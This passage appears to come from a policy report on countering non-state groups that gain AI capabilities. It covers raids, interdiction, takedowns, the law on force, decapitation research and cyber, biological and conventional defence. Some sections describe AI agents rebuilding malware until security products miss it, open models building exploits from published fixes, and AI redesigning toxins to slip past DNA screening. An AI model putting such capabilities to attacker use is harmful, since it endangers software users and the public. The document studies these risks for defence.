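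The same sect responded to police attention by dismantling its facilities in 1990, destroying equipment and chemicals in 1994 and early 1995, and attacking in March 1995. A government cannot know which response it will provoke, but it can shorten the time between when the group is first alerted and the raid, and search all the known sites at once. A company that closes a cell's accounts a week before the police are ready may alert the cell in a similar way.

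### The cargo of the BBC China

A government that can't raid a weapons programme may be able to stop its supplies. In the early 2000s a private network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was selling the Libyan government equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* relays an account of how the CIA penetrated the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts, while satellites tracked five containers to Dubai. There the network relabelled the parts as used machinery and transferred them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China.

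In October 2003 the owner of a German ship bound for Libya agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials seized cargo not listed on the manifest. The ship was less than two days from Libya at the time, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that investigators found several thousand components. The operation needed excellent intelligence but did not require an attack, because the German government and the shipping company cooperated.

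Libya renounced its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes in December. Secret talks had been under way for six months when the cargo was seized, but Libya had not yet set a date for inspectors to visit. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* argues that the cargo let American and British negotiators show how much they knew while protecting some of their sources. The seizure also exposed other branches of the network. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that it led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a massive system built to operate 1,000 centrifuges.

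Even this success was incomplete. One container of parts for advanced centrifuges stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, according to a confidential inspectors' report cited by the Mail & Guardian. The delivery did no harm because Libya had already renounced nuclear weapons and promptly disclosed it.

The network's information was harder to recover than its hardware. Iran had received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and RUSI notes that Iran's programme has advanced significantly in the two decades since the seizure. Investigators also found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to network members in Switzerland, but could not establish how many other copies existed.

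### Emotet's return and LockBit's decline

Police takedowns of criminal computer networks provide better measurements. Emotet was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Its operators sold access to other gangs, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used those servers to make the infected computers delete the malware. Most of the people behind Emotet remained free.

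Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, with help from another botnet, TrickBot. The US Justice Department had counted 1.6 million infected computers over roughly nine months before the takedown. Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, counted about 130,000 in the four months after the return. The counts used different methods and periods, but they suggest that the revived botnet was much smaller. It became inactive again in spring 2023.

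LockBit was the largest ransomware gang of 2023. It supplied software and a website to affiliates, the hackers who carried out the attacks, and took 20 percent of each ransom, according to the security company Trend Micro. On 19 February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized its websites and servers. The police obtained decryption keys for victims and found that LockBit had kept the data of some victims who had paid to have it deleted. In May they named the gang's alleged leader, a Russian citizen, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

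The gang was back online within a week, but it shrank. The NCA reported that active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and that monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent. The NCA was judging its own operation, but data stolen from LockBit in 2025 also point to a smaller gang. Arete, an incident-response company, found 75 people in the data with access to the affiliate system. The data also included 4,442 negotiation messages with victims, so the gang was still operating, and Arete still listed it as active in February 2026.

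The operation against LockBit probably had a longer effect than the one against Emotet because it attacked the gang's reputation as well as its servers. Affiliates had to wonder whether the police knew their names, and victims had less reason to pay for a promise to delete their stolen data. Computer Weekly credits the operation's success largely to this combination. Emotet depended less on the trust of affiliates and victims, so its operators mainly had to rebuild machines.

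LockBit's losses did not shrink ransomware as a whole. Check Point Research counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 at a later peak. Excluding one gang's unusually large campaign, the number of victims rose 5.3 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. These counts rely mainly on victims that gangs name on their websites, so they miss many who pay quickly. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the operation, but much of LockBit's activity clearly shifted to other groups.

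### The law on military force

When police cannot reach a group, a government may consider military force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force against other states, but a government can lawfully fight a group on another state's territory if that state consents or the Security Council authorises it. Otherwise, the government has to rely on the right of self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

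Many lawyers and governments think a state may also act just before an attack. They rely on an 1837 incident that also involved a non-state group operating from another country, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate. According to Lawfare, Britain's envoy accepted the standard but disputed the facts. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, applies the same standard to action against imminent attacks by non-state actors, which is preemption in the strict sense.

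Read literally, the *Caroline* standard may require a government to wait until it is too late to stop an attack. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed that governments also consider the likely scale of an attack and whether they will have another chance to stop it. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* makes the related argument that imminence is relevant to whether force is necessary but cannot replace the requirement of necessity. These approaches fit modern weapons better, but they also give more discretion to the government that wants to strike, which is rarely neutral about whether it will have another chance.

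The United States and some allies also argue that they may attack a group in another country without that country's consent if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. Just Security summarises the main objection, that the doctrine does not account for that country's own right to be free from attack. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) compares the doctrine with approaches based on the local state's responsibility, for instance for sending the group. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope) concludes that the doctrine lacks the consistent and widespread support that would make it customary law.

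Supporters point to a growing number of operations. Opinio Juris' *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (2026) contrasts the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who argues that state practice increasingly supports the doctrine, with Olivier Corten, who stresses its uncertain status. Small Wars Journal's *Self-Defense Without Consent* (2026) argues that governments affirm territorial integrity in principle but apply it unevenly. On 9 September 2025, for example, Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital. Qatar had hosted Hamas leaders for years and was mediating between Israel and Hamas, so it was able to deal with them. The strike killed a Qatari officer and missed the senior leaders, and Israel's prime minister later apologised to Qatar.

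### Why an AI capability fits these tests poorly

A group that only possesses a powerful model has not attacked anyone. It may use the model to write leaflets and balance its accounts, so possession is weak evidence of what the group will do or when. Possession of a rifle raises a similar problem, but a rifle has fewer peaceful uses and cannot be copied as a model can.

Imminence is also hard to detect. An army preparing to invade moves tanks towards a border, whereas a cyberattack may begin with one command and a pathogen may fit in a small bottle. Bethlehem's question of whether there will be another chance to act helps a little. If a cell is about to move a finished pathogen out of its only laboratory, the government may be facing its last chance, but if a group has downloaded a model, that chance probably passed before anyone noticed the download.

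Force must also be necessary, and it is hard to call a strike necessary if the attack could go ahead anyway. Destroying a laptop would not prevent an attack if an accomplice had a copy of the files. The legal argument for a strike is therefore stronger when the target is something the model helped to make, such as a missile on a launcher.

These rules on starting a conflict matter less when one is already under way. Nigeria can attack Boko Haram's factions on its own territory without proving that any particular attack is imminent, and a foreign air force can help if Nigeria agrees. The laws of war still protect civilians not directly taking part in the fighting. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, assembling a bomb in a workshop is not in itself direct participation, though the United States takes a broader view. Fighters in Boko Haram's AI units would normally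 be lawful targets as members of an armed group. A civilian abroad who pays for their chatbot subscriptions would probably not be, so an arrest is the appropriate response.

### The strike on El Shifa

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the El Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and hit training camps in Afghanistan. US officials said the factory was linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden. National Security Adviser Samuel Berger wrote that failing to act would have been "the height of irresponsibility" (reprinted in The Washington Times, 2005).

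The main physical evidence was a soil sample from beside the factory. US officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the officials released hardly any details of the analysis. The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned tests from an American chemist, who found no trace of EMPTA. A letter in The New York Review of Books defending the strike objected that the chemist had never visited Sudan, and that firefighters' water and seasonal rain had repeatedly washed the site before anyone collected the samples he tested.

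In April 2000 President Bill Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, drafted a reply for him that called the information "incomplete, but persuasive". The reply shows how heavily the case depended on the sample. Intelligence agencies had judged, partly from the sample, that the factory belonged to Sudan's military-industrial corporation. They then linked the factory to bin Laden partly through his links to the corporation. There was some separate evidence, including a defector's statement that bin Laden had invested in the factory. But at the time of the strike, officials did not know that Idris had bought it.

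A case that depends on several fairly likely claims can still be weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, a 70 percent chance that the sample was sound, a 70 percent chance that, if so, the chemical came from the factory, and a 70 percent chance that, if both were true, bin Laden was involved. The chance that all three were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. That might justify a search or tampering with a shipment, but it is a weak basis for destroying a factory that made medicines in a poor country.

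Later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, partly supported the claim that the network was trying to make chemical weapons in Khartoum, according to The New York Review of Books. His testimony is better evidence that the threat was real than that El Shifa was the right building. In 1999 the US government unfroze about $24 million of Idris's money rather than defend the freeze in court. The strikes did not stop al-Qaeda, which attacked the American warship *Cole* in 2000 and the United States itself in 2001. Destroying the factory also made it much harder to learn what had been inside.

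### What happens when a group loses its leader

A government may attack a group's leaders instead of its buildings. Political scientists call this decapitation, and three large studies reached different conclusions about it.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost a leader to death or arrest. She counted a removal as successful if the group was then inactive for two years. Losing a leader generally did not make a group more likely to collapse. Among religious groups, 17 percent collapsed after losing a leader, compared with 33 percent of those that kept theirs. Large and old groups were especially resilient.

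Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), measured how long 207 groups survived between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost a leader ended sooner. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect fell by about half over a group's first ten years and may have disappeared after about 20.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) covers insurgencies rather than terrorist groups in general. It compares successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, 118 in total, across 90 campaigns. After a successful attempt, the government was more likely to win, the war was more likely to end soon, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decline.

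The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. If a group fades away over five years after losing its leader, Jordan counts the decapitation as a failure, but Price may count it as a success. An insurgency can also lose a war without its organisation disappearing. The way governments choose targets could also bias a comparison like Jordan's. If they mostly hunt the leaders of strong groups, those groups will survive more often than others even if decapitation weakens them. Johnston's design deals with this best, because it compares successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, and luck often decides whether a bomb hits. But skilled governments may be better both at hitting leaders and at winning wars, which could bias his comparison too.

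Jordan and Price reach different headline conclusions, but both find that older groups are harder to destroy. Removing the leader is therefore more likely to destroy a new cell built around one organiser than to destroy al-Qaeda. Arresting a leader may work as well as killing one, since Price found no clear difference between the two, and a prisoner can answer questions. Killing a leader can also remove a restraint on attacks against civilians. Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau found in 2017 that militant groups in the Afghanistan–Pakistan region and the Palestinian territories attacked civilians more after successful strikes on their leaders.

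None of these studies measured whether a group lost a technical skill. A sect may depend more on its only virologist than on its religious leader. If an AI model can teach a successor, the virologist becomes easier to replace, which weakens the case for killing technical experts. But a chatbot is a poor substitute for laboratory practice, so losing an expert could still delay a biological project far more than a software project.

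### When force has an advantage

Military force is most useful when the group depends on something scarce that stays in one place, the government knows where it is, the group cannot replace it quickly, and no cooperative police force can reach it. If local police can reach it, a raid achieves the same result and preserves the evidence. The BBC China's cargo was scarce and slow to replace, but military force was unnecessary because the shipowner cooperated. LockBit's servers were easy to replace, and bombing them would have achieved less than copying their contents did.

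Software fails the first condition once anyone has copied it. Suppose that a group keeps a stolen model on n separate computers and that an operation has an 80 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.8ⁿ

If each copy of a model has an independent 80 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying every copy is 80 percent with one copy, 33 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. Destroying only some of them achieves little, because the group can duplicate a surviving copy in minutes or hours. By contrast, destroying 800 of 1,000 centrifuges would leave their owner with a fifth of the original capacity and a long repair job.

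A group that loses an open-weight model can download it again. The same problem already exists with criminal software. Khalil, writing for the security company DeepStrike, notes that unrelated attackers reuse leaked copies of the tool that builds LockBit's ransomware, and a raid on LockBit cannot remove those copies.

Force could still help while only one stolen copy of a model exists. If thieves had just taken an unreleased model and were storing it at a single known site, a raid within hours might contain the theft. But the government would have to be sure that nobody had already sent the files elsewhere, and it would rarely have time to find out.

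No government appears to have publicly used force against a non-state group because of its AI work. Secret sabotage may have occurred, and governments have attacked groups that also used AI. The nearest public precedents involve hacking. In August 2015 an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker and recruiter for the Islamic State. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Israel said it had already stopped their cyberattack, and it was exchanging fire with Hamas at the time. Neither case supports attacking a group in peacetime over what it might do with an AI model.

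The weapons cell that Anthropic found in Yemen comes closer to meeting the conditions for military force. It had rocket hardware, no friendly police could reach it, and replacing a workshop or launcher would probably take longer than opening a new AI account. A strike could set back the cell's rocket programme if an intelligence service knew where the hardware was. But the strike could not recover the guidance software, which the cell might already have shared with another workshop.

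## Checking whether defence is enough

When neither a ban nor a strike can take back AI software that a group has copied, a government may have to try to make the group's attacks fail instead. This is most likely to work where there is a defensive advantage, meaning that an advance in AI reduces the harm attackers can do once both sides have it. A hospital can use the same model as a ransomware gang to find flaws in its software and repair them, but the gang needs only one flaw that the hospital has missed.

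### When more investment favours defenders

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks. When attackers and defenders both invest more in these models, the growth favours attackers at first and defenders later.

The cyber model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. Suppose that a program has N flaws, and that attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. The attackers can then expect

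zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers have 9 zero-days. They have 25 if each side finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. A thorough search by the defenders leaves few flaws for attackers to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth much more than twice as much when complete as when half-built, because an invader can walk around half a wall.

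The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. New code hurts the defenders because it can add flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but in practice they still have to repair it. If they repair a share u of the flaws they find, the attackers have

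usable flaws = A × (N − u × D) ÷ N

With u at one half, the attackers have 9.5 usable flaws when each side finds 10, 37.5 when each finds 50, and 50 when each finds all 100, so the number never falls. In this version of the model, growing investment can start to reduce that number only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find.

For AI, defence is most likely to be enough if defenders get a new capability before attackers do, can find most weaknesses, can deploy repairs quickly, and face attacks that need several steps to succeed.

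### How long defenders have

The most capable models are usually closed, and open-weight models match them some months later. Defenders with early access to a closed model can use this lag to repair their systems before attackers can download something equally good. A system is then exposed for

exposure = repair time − lag

or not at all if the repairs finish first. Suppose that the lag is four months. With invented repair times, a browser maker that needs three months finishes a month early, while a water company that needs 12 months is exposed for eight. The table gives the months of exposure for other lags.

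| Repair time | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Estimates of the real lag depend on the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on a general index of capability. For hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's own cyber estimate, published in October in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was six to seven months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The newest general estimate is shorter: Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, which would leave the browser maker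 almost no margin.

Other cyber tests give mixed results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But in simulated company networks built by the evaluation firm Vals, an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent of the attack goals and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Defenders should plan on the shorter estimates, because finishing early does less harm than leaving systems open. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do slightly better.

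Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The calculation assumes that attackers have to wait for an open model, but a group that steals a closed model or gets past its safeguards does not have to wait. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This suggests that restrictions hold attackers back, although Anthropic could count only what it detected. The lag also gives no benefit to an organisation without early access. If it can start repairs only when the open model appears, it is exposed until they are finished.

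### What early access has achieved

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. In October the company opened a wider programme with three tiers. Maintainers of open-source software can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malware. In the highest, a few organisations vetted jointly by Anthropic and the US government are allowed to test power grids, flight systems and bank transfers.

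OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Since November, selected customers in one part of it, Daybreak Red, have had access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help repair them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated all 81 flaws as high severity and has released repairs for many of them. OpenAI's researchers also developed working ways to exploit 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

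A good team can fix bugs quickly and may still be far from finding them all. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A stronger model later found another 81 serious flaws, even though Firefox was already one of the most closely examined programs in the world. Each new generation of models may therefore expose more flaws, and a defender that needs 12 months for repairs may never catch up.

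*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on results. It compares firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The extra disclosures evidently did not help attackers, but this is not evidence that attacks became rarer. The gain in disclosures shrinks to about 40 percent when the comparison is with large non-Chinese firms, according to a social media summary of the study that Mediafax reproduces.

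Small open-source projects have fared much worse. Anthropic's own scan of 281 projects found 23,019 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By 22 May, the projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws. By November, the findings had grown to 37,966, of which 217, or 0.6 percent, were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

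That percentage makes the programme look worse than it is. It appears to leave out repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own software, and Anthropic had not yet sent many of the findings to anyone. Even so, 97 repairs for 1,596 reports is only 6 percent, far below the one half that the adapted model requires. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. Some reports also waste the time of the people who receive them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34. More early access would not fix the shortage, but paying people to check and repair flaws might.

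### When a repair reveals the flaw

Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and developers of open-source software often publish repairs days before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open model, access to repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each in computing. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

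The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Mozilla updates Firefox weekly. If it publishes a repair six days before an update and an attacker needs two days, even users who update at once are exposed for four days. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on preparation, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. Keeping source code private does not prevent such attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, without the source code, worked backwards from 21 repairs of flaws in the core of Windows and produced eight complete attacks.

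Most organisations install updates much more slowly than browsers do. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at serious flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet. Over a year, organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of them, and the median repair took 32 days. An attacker who is ready within two days would have about a month to use a flaw that took the median time to repair.

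Software makers can shorten the gap by keeping fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Hospitals and factories have a harder problem, because an update may force them to stop a machine they need, and some old equipment no longer gets updates.

### Attackers who rebuild their tools

Defenders also try to recognise an attacker's software and block it. Until recently, an attacker whose tool was blocked had to put a lot of work into writing a new one. The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's September report automated that work. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get past such detection faster than defenders can update it, "at least in theory".

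The qualification matters because Anthropic gives no measured times for either side. The group was also an arm of a state or close to one. But criminals automate their attacks too, and some are very fast. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the objection that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

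Attackers can get past a defence that recognises a particular tool by rebuilding their malware, but this does not reopen vulnerabilities that the defender has fixed. Defenders can therefore rely less on recognising malware and more on fixing vulnerabilities, limiting what each account can reach, and watching for odd behaviour, such as a clerk's account copying an entire database.

### Attacks that need several steps

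An attacker who finds a flaw usually still has to get past other protections. To attack the latest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published flaw with another that Mozilla did not know about. Mozilla has since fixed the second flaw, which should make similar attacks harder. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that AI models looked for a way through and failed after an earlier change to the browser's design removed a whole class of escape routes.

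AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. If a model gets one try at each step and succeeds 90 percent of the time, it completes all 32 steps in about 3 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it completes them in 72 percent. Requiring many steps therefore protects a network well against mediocre models but only weakly against very good ones. Real intruders can often retry failed steps. Nobody was watching AISI's network, but alert defenders would have a chance to catch the intruder at each failed try.

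### How far cyber defence can go

Autumn 2026 was the first real test of the warnings about capable open models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been an open model from the start, since GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level without much visible harm. Epoch's six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have been quite that good. Critical vulnerabilities then surged in what some people called "Black October", reported hacks increased, and emergency responders were overworked. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. Public infrastructure had not collapsed, which counts against the direst forecasts, though a few months is a short test.

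Organisations that update automatically and divide their networks into separate parts can largely rely on defence instead of preventive action against criminal gangs and militants. They need to, because no police force can find every gang. For a water company with a 12-month backlog of updates, defence only delays attackers, so the authorities still need to disrupt groups that are preparing to attack it.

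Cyber defence can also deter by denial, but cheap AI makes this harder. Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry long aimed to make exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Any gang can afford an exploit that costs $1,000. If a gang hopes for a $2 million ransom and fears no punishment, the exploit is worth buying unless defences cut its chance of success below 0.05 percent, which no defence can do. But if the gang also expects the 2 percent chance of punishment from the earlier ransomware example, with its expected cost of $0.4 million, it gives up once its chance of success falls below about 20 percent, so even an imperfect defence can deter it.

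### Biology

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines, but a government protecting people against a new virus has to manufacture doses and give them to one person after another. Early access to a better AI model does not remove that delay, and defenders still cannot know which pathogen an attacker will choose. AISI's lag is of little use here because the tests behind it covered only hacking.

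The fastest biological defence is to screen DNA orders before anyone has built a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, and a check takes hours or days. But in 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the team helped to update the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

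Screening is only as good as the suppliers that do it worst. If each of ten suppliers has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing a dangerous order, a plotter who tries them all has a 65 percent chance that at least one will ship it. If the suppliers told one another about refused orders, the plotter's chances would fall with each attempt. Screening also helps preventive action, because a refused order gives the police a name and a delivery address.

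Once a pathogen is spreading, defenders must first detect it. Laboratories can test patients and sewage for unusual viruses, which takes days or weeks. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner lets the response begin when the outbreak is one-sixteenth the size. Earlier detection gives hospitals and governments time to isolate patients and distribute masks, although it does not stop an attack.

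Vaccines take the longest. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. At the same doubling rate, an unchecked outbreak would grow about a million-fold in that time, so governments would still need other measures to slow the spread. Stockpiles avoid the wait for known pathogens, and the United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

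In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) discuss a national system for rapidly distributing countermeasures, similar to civil defence. They doubt that governments will pay for it, because governments have rarely wanted to spend much on threats that may never materialise. They are also sceptical of the alternatives, since safeguards on AI models are brittle and nobody can control what foreign countries release.

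Biological defence therefore cannot replace preventive action against a group that is seriously trying to make a contagious weapon. It gives more time to act before an attack by making materials harder to get, and after one by slowing the disease. The difficulty of laboratory work adds further delay, since most novices in the 2025 trial failed with or without AI. Screening can also deter a lone attacker by denial, but it is less likely to deter a sect that has its own scientists and can work for years.

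### Conventional weapons

Defenders against bombs, rockets and drones have to protect physical places, each of which needs its own equipment. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that their pattern is unlikely to hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms. A military base can surround itself with nets, jammers and guns until few gaps are left. Fast missiles are much harder to stop, and an attacker can often add missiles or decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Even drones can be expensive to stop. In the Red Sea, American warships have used missiles costing around $2 million to shoot down Houthi drones worth a small fraction of that.

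Suppose a country has 500 bases, markets and power stations that a movement might attack with drones, and protecting each one costs $1 million (these numbers are invented). A government with $100 million can protect 100 of them. The movement will probably turn to the other 400, as hijackers turned to other kinds of hostage-taking once airports had metal detectors. Buying more equipment helps the public as a whole only when it covers most of the targets worth attacking, or when it protects the sites where an attack would do the most harm.

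Repairs also spread slowly. If a movement uses AI to design a drone that resists jamming, the defenders have to replace jammers at one site after another. Some drones in Ukraine already receive their control signal through a thin optical cable instead of by radio, so jammers can't block it.

Defence can replace preventive action at a few well-guarded sites, such as nuclear plants, where it also deters by denial. Across a whole country, it mainly gives a government more time, and a raid on one drone workshop may protect more markets than the government could afford to guard.
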